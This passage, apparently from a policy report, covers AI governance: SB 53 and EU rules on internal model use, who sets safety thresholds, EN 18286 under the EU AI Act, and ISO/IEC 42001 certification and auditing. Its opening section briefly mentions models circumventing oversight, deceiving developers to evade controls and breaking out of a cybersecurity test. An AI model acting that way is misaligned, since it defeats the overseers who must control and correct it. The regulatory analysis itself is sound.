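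The Code goes further than the exclusion suggests, because its signatories commit to safeguards throughout a model's lifecycle, and the decision under Measure 4.2 includes whether to continue development. However, the chapter concerns models that a provider places on the EU market, and the Model Report is due only before that happens. If a company used a powerful model only for its own research and never sold it, the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

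SB 53 covers internal use more directly. It requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models and "in some cases" to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and damaged only computers might fall outside both definitions. Developers should address such cases in their own rules without waiting for the law to settle the question. Those rules should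 be based on what a model can access, such as the internet or company servers, and apply from the first training run in which it can use tools.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Developers have two good arguments for writing their own frameworks. They hold much of the relevant expertise, as *Trust but Verify* acknowledges, and they can change a threshold within weeks of learning something new. OpenAI announced a revision of its framework soon after the Hugging Face incident, whereas a standards committee would have needed years.

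Public thresholds would also require measurements that do not exist. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Experts disagree about methods even for cyberattacks and weapons. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before these methods are ready, the federal rules that replace them will not yet work.

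The argument against letting developers set their own thresholds is that they suffer only part of the harm from a mistake but gain most of the benefit from a launch. They can also relax a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attaches conditions, including a public acknowledgement and a check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, the clause lets the least careful company influence the others' safeguards. A public threshold that applied to every developer would remove that pressure.

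ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group, would let developers contribute to standards but leave the final decision to a federal regulator. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The main elements are:

- minimum standards for each developer's framework, which the regulator updates regularly and may not lower
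- coverage of internal use as well as release
- two separate checks, one on whether a developer follows its framework and one on whether the framework is good enough
- emergency orders to halt dangerous activity, which lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

Separating the two checks is the most useful idea here, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The rule against lowering standards is more doubtful. ARI allows technical requirements to relax if safety margins stay the same, but the measurements are so poor that a regulator would struggle to show the margins hadn't changed.

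A regulator that keeps revising its rules depends on the companies with the most technical knowledge, and Khan points out that this leaves it open to their influence. The proposals differ on what happens when a model fails testing. Under OpenAI's, the government would have to test a model before release but couldn't block it, and the company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic has proposed a system like aviation's, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

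The federal government has its own threshold, which is secret. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The order asks developers that take part voluntarily to give the government access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the director of the National Security Agency both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the partners.

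Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of test attacks would help attackers. But developers cannot plan around a secret threshold, and the public cannot judge whether it is strict enough. The government could publish the capability that concerns it and keep only the test questions secret.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Public bodies should probably decide which capabilities are unacceptable without safeguards, and how strong the safeguards must be, because those decisions concern everyone who bears the risk. Developers can then propose the tests, provided that outsiders check them. For example, a public rule might prohibit releasing a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon until its safeguards have withstood 1,000 hours of attack by independent testers.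 People could dispute that figure, but a company could not change it shortly before a launch.

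## Showing compliance with the EU AI Act through European standards

Providers of high-risk AI systems must meet the EU AI Act's requirements whether or not a suitable standard exists. A harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request to support the Act, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard for the Act to complete the whole legal procedure.

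### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify how to measure it. A standard gains legal effect in five steps:

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
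| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on listed subjects | May 2023; a new request in 2025 matched the adopted Act |
| Drafting | The committee writes the text, and national bodies comment and vote | Enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, formal vote closed in June, publication in July |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the text with the Act and the request | Complete by October 2026 |
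| Citation | A Commission decision lists the standard in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |
| Presumption | Authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers | From citation |

The enquiry dates come from Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records the citation as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The procedure took almost three years and five months from the first request.

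In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the Act and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft the technical content. The AI Office then checks the finished text against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For instance, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible.

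One of these criteria calls for requirements on the product, not on a company's competence or resources, so it fits quality management badly. Article 17 of the Act itself requires providers to manage their resources, and the draft of EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources. The Commission presumably applied this criterion flexibly.

The Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements.

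Suppose an authority inspects a Lyon firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. Without a harmonised standard, the firm has to explain why its own procedures satisfy the Act. If it follows EN 18286, the authority presumes that they do. The authority can still check whether the firm follows the standard, and it can rebut the presumption with evidence of a breach. The presumption doesn't extend to matters outside the standard, such as whether the software is accurate.

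On a strict reading of the Act, EN 18286 could give a presumption of conformity on technical documentation (Article 11) but not on quality management (Article 17). Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The recitals of the European Commission's 2025 request also mention a presumption only for Articles 9 to 15. The Commission evidently takes a broader view, since it requested a standard for Article 17, and a July 2026 amendment to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections. The broader reading will probably prevail, but a cautious provider should still keep a short record of how it meets each point of Article 17.

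### What EN 18286 requires

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the draft standard, which applies to every sector, as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the definition in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that satisfies employers but unlawfully disadvantages older applicants is a poor-quality product.

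Article 17(1) lists thirteen things, lettered (a) to (m), that a quality management system must contain. The table matches them with the main clauses of the October 2025 draft and gives examples of records the Lyon firm could keep. The published edition numbers some subclauses differently.

| Clause | Subject | Points of Article 17(1) | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Compliance strategy and documents | (a), (e), (k) | List of legal requirements, with the method chosen for each |
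| 5 and 6 | Management and planning | (m) | Name of the director who can stop a release |
| 7 | Resources, competence and communication | (j), (l) | Training records, and a contact for authorities |
| 8 | Risk, design, testing, data and product documentation | (b), (c), (d), (f), (g) | Risk file, test results for each group of applicants, origin of the training data |
| 9 | Operation, suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents | (a), (h), (i), (l) | Monthly check of shortlists, and an incident procedure |
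| 10 | Review and improvement | None directly | Minutes of the yearly review |

The compliance strategy in clause 4 must cover the quality management system itself, the essential requirements, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. To meet each essential requirement, the provider chooses a harmonised standard, another standard or a solution of its own, and documents the strategy.

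Clause 8 covers the period from the system's first design to its release. Under the draft's notes on verification, a provider can go beyond laboratory tests when checking controls on risks to fundamental rights. It can consult people who may be affected, have independent experts review the controls, or test them in real conditions. The Lyon firm could ask a disability organisation to examine how the software treats gaps in a CV.

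Clause 9 covers the period after release. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The firm can retrain its software monthly without a new assessment if it planned the retraining and stays within the limits it set. It would need a new assessment to sell the same software for promotion decisions.

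The second definition, of a "serious incident", includes death, serious injury and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the firm finds through monitoring that the software has unlawfully excluded women, it must normally tell the authorities within 15 days, even though nobody has been physically hurt.

### What the presumption covers

The presumption covers only the legal requirements listed in the standard's Annex ZA. The draft has a counterpart for every point of Article 17(1), but dealing with the same subject does not prove that the presumption covers that point. Before relying on the presumption, the firm should check each point against Annex ZA of the published edition, including any exclusions or notes.

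Point (g) requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. EN 18286 makes risk management part of the company's procedures, but Naderi and colleagues, who work for the certification body BSI, stress that the standard is not itself a risk management system. A separate standard, prEN 18228, covers the method for managing risk, but it is still a draft.

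Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with all the requirements in Section 2. A provider can use EN 18286 to organise how it writes, checks and stores these documents. Following the standard does not produce the accuracy results, data descriptions or risk analysis that belong in them, so a provider with perfect document control can still have an inadequate technical file.

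The citation in October therefore had a limited effect. Providers can now build a quality management system on a text the Commission has accepted, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the remaining standards for the Act were still drafts in mid-2026.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 compared

A company that already runs an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 has done much of the organisational work. The comparison below combines the draft's clause headings with the assessment by Naderi and colleagues.

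| EN 18286 (draft clauses) | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Scope | Clause 4 | EN 18286 starts from a defined set of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001 from the organisation |
| 4.4 Compliance strategy | None | The provider plans how it will meet the Act, including conformity assessment |
| 4.5 Documents | Clause 7.5 | Little; EN 18286 ties evidence to each system |
| 5 Management | Clause 5 | Little |
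| 6 Planning | Clause 6 | Objectives in EN 18286 serve legal compliance |
| 7 Support | Clause 7 | EN 18286 adds communication with authorities and notified bodies |
| 8 Product realisation | Clause 8 and controls in Annex A | Design and testing requirements apply to each system; under ISO/IEC 42001 the company selects its controls |
| 9.4 Monitoring after sale | Clause 9 and a control in Annex A | The Act requires monitoring of each product, not just of the organisation's performance |
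| 9.5 Serious incidents | Controls on reporting in Annex A | EN 18286 covers the Act's duty to notify authorities |
| 10 Review and improvement | Clauses 9 and 10 | Little |

The difference in clause 8 matters most in practice. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the Lyon firm could exclude a control on data preparation if it gave a good reason, but the Act requires it to have procedures for managing data, whatever the result of its own risk assessment.

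An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has deliberately not cited that standard for the Act. The Commission assessed the standard for Article 17 and found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that each product meets the law.

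The firm can still reuse its internal audits, training and document control, and show them to an authority as evidence. It has to add a compliance strategy, requirements for each AI system, monitoring and incident reporting. One combined set of procedures is usually better than two, because employees with two sets will follow one and neglect the other.

EN 18286 is much less useful for products that are not high-risk, such as the Ohio company's customer-service agent. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an assessor could apply about 47 per cent of its clauses as written to the provider of such a product, and another 37 per cent after reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent, which includes much of the compliance strategy, would have little or no content. BSI's concession that the standard does not suit everyone is somewhat more credible because BSI sells certification and training for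 these standards.

### When providers may assess themselves

Choosing standards and assessing conformity are separate steps, and the Act sets different assessment routes for different systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Annex I lists EU product laws.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls | The provider |
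| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as face recognition in a crowd | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the EU's Machinery Regulation requires |

The Lyon firm and the Porto company that sorts ambulance calls can therefore assess themselves, even if they use no harmonised standard. Naderi and colleagues wrongly state in a slide that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. A small firm that relied on this claim could pay for an assessment the law does not require.

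In a self-assessment, the provider:

1. verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17
2. examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the essential requirements
3. checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in an EU database. Because the provider assesses its own system, the CE mark on hiring software does not mean an outsider has tested it. Authorities can inspect the software later, but by then it may already have rejected thousands of applicants.

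A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It also checks periodically that the provider still follows its approved system.

Some product laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI component, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Section 2 requirements for the AI. Applying EN 18286 alone falls far short of this condition.

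There may also be a shortage of assessors. Under the amended Act, bodies already notified under the Annex I product laws can assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if they have shown they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer should ask its notified body early whether the body has applied, and for which types of AI, because designations follow a list of codes for products and technologies.

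### Complying without a harmonised standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses none does not get the presumption of conformity and has to show by other means that it meets each requirement. Its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted. The CEN draft gives the example of a fall detector company that develops its own technical solution from a thorough risk assessment of fall detection.

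The Lyon firm could similarly use the published ISO/IEC specification on treating unwanted bias, add its own tests, and explain why the two together satisfy the Act's rules on data. This may be sound engineering, but an authority might reject the reasoning after the product is on sale. Biometric providers that take this approach also lose the option of assessing themselves.

The Commission could fill the gap by adopting "common specifications", its own technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it did not plan any at that stage. It preferred to support the standards committee and possibly issue guidance, which can be helpful but gives no presumption of conformity. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

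### The delay and the new dates

The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the original request called for standards by April 2025. In February 2025, two months before that deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission found basic problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

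In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures that let a draft skip the formal vote if it passes its enquiry and let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so it still needed a formal vote. Skipping that vote gives national bodies less opportunity to reject changes made in response to comments, and a small drafting group can more easily overlook consumers or workers.

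Legislators then moved the deadline. Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it entered into force, six days before the old deadline. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring
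- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I.

The recitals give two reasons for the change, the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. CEN is forecast to publish prEN 18228, on risk management, at the end of March 2027. If it meets that date and citation takes another three months, as it did for EN 18286, providers of Annex III systems will have about five months to adapt. A failed enquiry could use up most of that time. The Lyon firm should therefore start its risk file from the draft and leave time for corrections.

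A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives the Lyon firm an incentive to leave an old model alone, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

The European Parliament and Council also reduced the work for smaller companies. These companies can provide technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and can scale their quality management system to their size. The level of protection must stay the same. For example, a firm of forty people can put one person in charge of several procedures, but it can't skip testing.

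Machinery moved to a different part of Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards where they cover the same requirements.

### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

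Critics object that private committees with strong industry representation are deciding questions about fundamental rights, and that the public normally has to buy the resulting texts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work on AI. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working documents.

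The available figures do not show whether companies dominate the committee. A 2025 survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The European Commission cited this survey in its reply but acknowledged that it holds no official statistics. The survey combines very different groups, and an "independent" may have corporate clients. The number of experts is also a poor guide to how much of the text each of them writes.

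Outsiders cannot easily check the survey either. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who said what in meetings.

In its defence, the Commission argued that standards need technical knowledge, much of which industry holds, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the complainant's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It also pointed out that it reviews standards before citing them, and that member states and Parliament have the right to object afterwards.

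To provide some counterweight, the EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC, for standards work on all subjects. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. These groups have real positions in the standards process, but the Commission's own evaluation found that the length and cost of the process and a lack of expertise still hold them back.

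In an annex to the reply, CEN and CENELEC point to the public enquiry. They have also set up a website for the AI committee and send out a newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. They say these efforts go beyond what is customary for other standards.

A Court of Justice judgment of 5 March 2024 changed access to the texts of harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Court held that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The Official Journal still publishes only a standard's reference, but people can ask the Commission for the text.

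In the Commission's view, this right begins when a standard is cited, so it has covered EN 18286 since October 2026 but does not cover the drafts on risk and bias or the committee's minutes. The Commission argues that these have no legal effect yet and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The legal distinction is reasonable, but it means the public can claim a right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence the text.

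The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). That finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether private bodies should settle questions about rights.

The objection applies less to EN 18286, which mostly organises a company's work, than to the drafts on risk and bias, which affect how much harm a provider may leave in place. For those drafts, publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's main clients would partly answer the objection. Unlike a ban on conflicts of interest, disclosure would not exclude anyone whose expertise the committee needs.

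## Obtaining and reading a certificate

The retailer that buys the Ohio company's customer-service agent wants the company to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the company has to find a certification body to audit its management system. The initial audit has two stages. If the company passes, the certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

### From application to renewal

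In its application, the company states its scope, its role and the number of people who work on the agent. The certification body checks that it has auditors who understand the technology and the business, sets the length of the audit and signs a contract. The company should complete an internal audit and a management review before the auditors arrive, because they will ask for the results.

Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, describes the usual timing at Schellman, a US certification body:

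| Step | Usual length | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 to 2 days | Review the scope, policies, assessment methods and statement of applicability |
| Interval | 4 to 12 weeks, at most 6 months | Wait while the company deals with their concerns |
| Stage 2 | 3 to 9 days or more | Test whether the processes and controls work in practice |
| Surveillance | 2 to 5 days or more, every year | Check a sample of the system |
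| Renewal | Every three years | Audit the whole system again |

In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents. Suppose they notice that the company's impact assessment covers only English, although the agent has also answered shoppers in Spanish since April. They report this as an area of concern, and the company has until stage 2 to extend the assessment.

In stage 2, the auditors interview staff and ask for records. One auditor picks 10 of the year's 100 releases and asks the head of engineering for the test results and signed decision for each. Nine files are complete, but the tenth has no signature, so the auditor records a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. One missing signature is minor, but it would probably be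 major if the company still had no impact assessment for Spanish-speaking shoppers.

The company has to find the cause of each nonconformity and correct it. For a minor one, the certification body can accept a plan for doing this. For a major one, it has to verify the correction before it issues the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant certification.

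The first surveillance audit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision. The auditors follow up earlier nonconformities, look at complaints and changes, and check some of the controls. A certification body can suspend a company's certificate if the company refuses the audit or persistently fails to meet the requirements, and can later narrow the certificate's scope or withdraw it.

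An audit with no findings is weaker evidence than it seems, because auditors work from samples. If 5 of a company's 100 releases went live untested, a random sample of 10 would contain none of them 58 per cent of the time. An experienced auditor improves the odds of finding one by choosing the releases most likely to have been rushed, such as those just before the Christmas season.

### The rules for certification bodies

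ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, lists each requirement of both standards. A certification body applying for accreditation notes which of its procedures addresses each requirement, and the assessors mark whether it complies.

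A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses and check whether a client is ready for the audit. Tamura recommends this readiness check to find gaps early. An auditor can point out that the impact assessment leaves out Spanish speakers, but cannot recommend a specific fix.

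These rules leave one conflict of interest in place, because the client chooses and pays the certification body. NABCB's checklist requires a certification body to show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, which is difficult to prove. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit or when an auditor had visited the factory before. Those audits checked working conditions against codes of conduct, but an AI developer's auditors have similar incentives. A customer can reasonably ask how long the same auditors have been auditing the developer.

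ISO/IEC 42006 also sets requirements for auditors' competence. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, though team members can divide the more technical subjects among themselves. Together, they must know all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and, when there are signs of serious harm to people, be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed. For the Ohio company, the team would need someone who understands language models and someone who understands retail.

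A mandatory annex bases the length of the audit on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for other factors. Headcount is a poor starting point for AI, since five engineers can run a system that makes decisions about millions of people. The adjustments therefore matter a lot, and a customer should ask how many days the auditors spent and how the certification body arrived at that number.

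The certification body needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage connected with a client's failure to meet ISO/IEC 42001, but it is not product liability insurance.

### Certifying the AI system itself

The draft ISO/IEC 42007 would help organisations set up schemes to certify AI systems such as the agent itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover. According to DIN's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), the enquiry draft dates from August. The draft is guidance, so the scheme's owner, such as a regulator or a trade association, would set the requirements.

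ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) is an early draft, and its details may have changed since. Under the draft, the scheme's owner first defines which AI system the certificate covers, its intended use and the stages of its life cycle. The owner then chooses from a list of 25 properties, including accuracy, privacy and robustness, and turns each chosen property into a requirement an assessor can check. The owner also decides whether the assessor will test, inspect or audit, and how deeply.

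Under such a scheme, the Ohio company's certificate could read: "Version 3.2, refund requests in English, correct decision in at least 97 per cent of test cases for each group of shoppers." The retailer would learn much more about the product from this than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate would also go out of date sooner, because the supplier might replace the underlying model a few months later. The early draft sets aside a clause for patches and updates. Requiring a full assessment after each update would cost too much for a product that changes every week, but if the scheme ignored updates, its certificates would soon cover only versions that are no longer in use.

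The drafters disagreed about "joint certification", which would combine a certificate for the AI system with one for the organisation's management. Supporters thought it offered the strongest basis for trust. Others replied that many product schemes already check the manufacturer's management, so a new label would only cause confusion. A third group wanted to certify only the AI system, because a management system standard lets the organisation set its own objectives, which may be too low.

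The third group is right about ISO/IEC 42001, but a test of version 3.2 is weak evidence that the company will test version 3.3 properly. For products that change often, it makes sense to check both the product and the company's management system. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 already allows a product scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks.

### Reading Anthropic's certificate

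Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 13 January 2025 and provides the certificate on its Trust Center. The table combines information from the announcement, an Anthropic help page, and an industry registry entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025).

| Line | Public information | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Anthropic, PBC | Check that this is the company named in the contract |
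| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The certificate covers a management system, not a model |
| Scope | The help page lists the certification under commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | Only the scope statement on the certificate settles what it covers |
| Exclusions | The help page refers users of Claude Free, Pro and Max to a separate page | Do not assume that the certificate covers consumer products |
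| Certifier | Schellman Compliance, LLC | Ask Schellman to confirm that the certificate is valid |
| Accreditation | ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) | An outside authority has checked Schellman's competence |
| Dates | Announced 13 January 2025; registry entry created or renewed 21 October 2025 | Neither is necessarily the date of issue |

A three-year certificate announced in January 2025 should expire by about January 2028. At least one surveillance audit is already due, so a customer should ask for the result.

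The dates on a certificate are easy to misread because the issue date may apply only to the latest version. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), which concerns information security, gives an original registration date of November 2011, an issue date of May 2024 and an expiry date of June 2026. The holder had therefore held a certificate for more than twelve years when this version was issued. A disclaimer states that the certificate does not guarantee against security breaches.

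"Exclusions" can also mean the Annex A controls that a company has left out. A customer that cares about, say, the origin of training data should therefore ask for the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

Other companies' certificates vary in scope. The title of Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* refers to the whole company, but the certificate covers one family of language models, Granite. Schellman completed the process in under three months and found no nonconformities. AWS announced a certificate for four named services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Microsoft's certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Business Chat, and its certifier, Mastermind, is accredited by a different American body, the International Accreditation Service.

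Anthropic describes its certification as independent validation that it has a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. That is a fair description of what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. The certification does not mean that Schellman tested whether a particular Claude model gives true answers, resists misuse or could help someone build a weapon. It also does not show that the capability thresholds in Anthropic's own safety framework are strict enough. The certificate will remain valid through several generations of models.

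Secondhand lists of certified companies can be wrong. CEPA says OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists only ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 and SOC 2 for its business products. All three concern security and privacy. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two more ISO standards in those fields, but not ISO/IEC 42001. A customer should assume that OpenAI does not hold the certificate unless the company or a certifier can produce it.

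### Evidence from other industries

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones is misleading, because well-run companies may be more likely to apply. Researchers call this a selection effect. To separate it from the effect of the standard, they compare similar companies before and after some of them are certified, or adjust statistically for differences between the companies.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied the quality management standard ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard went out of business far less often than those that did not, and the adopters that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

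A certificate can itself bring in business. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after they were certified, but better operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, which suggests that the certificate worked mainly as a signal. *AI Certification* (2021) cites this study and proposes certificates as a way to close the information gap between AI developers and outsiders. AI customers also find it hard to learn about developers, so a certificate could win a developer business without making its product any safer.

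The evidence is more encouraging where the standard directly addresses the harm. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 US facilities and found, after correcting for selection, that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, spent less time in breach of the Clean Air Act. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used US injury records to study OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of today's ISO standard on occupational safety. Workplaces that obtained the certificate were already safer than others, and certification then reduced their injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent.

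Averages like these include companies that adopt a standard only on paper. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in depth and found that many of the procedures were ceremonial, with staff preparing documents for the auditors while daily work went on much as before. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, although both had the same certificate.

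Customers can influence which kind of company they get. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO 9000-certified firms in China followed the standard more closely in their daily work when their customers valued it, monitored them and were likely to penalise lapses. The retailer should therefore occasionally ask the Ohio company for last month's test results.

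### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. *Skin deep*, a medical case report, notes that PIP implants rupture earlier and more often than others. *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse* records that the French medicines regulator stopped their sale in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received them.

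PIP had a certified quality system throughout. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for the implants, had approved the design file and audited the company regularly. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial silicone before the auditors came.

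The Court held that the law at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. However, the body had to act if it had evidence that a product might not comply. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, although the firm maintained that PIP had deceived it.

The auditors missed the fraud because they relied on documents that PIP had prepared for them. Two simple checks could have exposed it. PIP's invoices would have shown that it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, and a laboratory could have analysed an implant from a hospital's stock. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test products.

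An AI company could deceive its auditors in a similar way. The Ohio company might test its agent on an expensive model and then send most live conversations to a cheaper one. Its release files would not reveal the switch. An auditor could detect it by comparing the model supplier's invoices with the number of conversations. The retailer could also test the live agent by submitting 50 refund requests under ordinary shoppers' names. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires neither check. Both would also catch honest mistakes, such as a live system whose settings differ from those in the tests.

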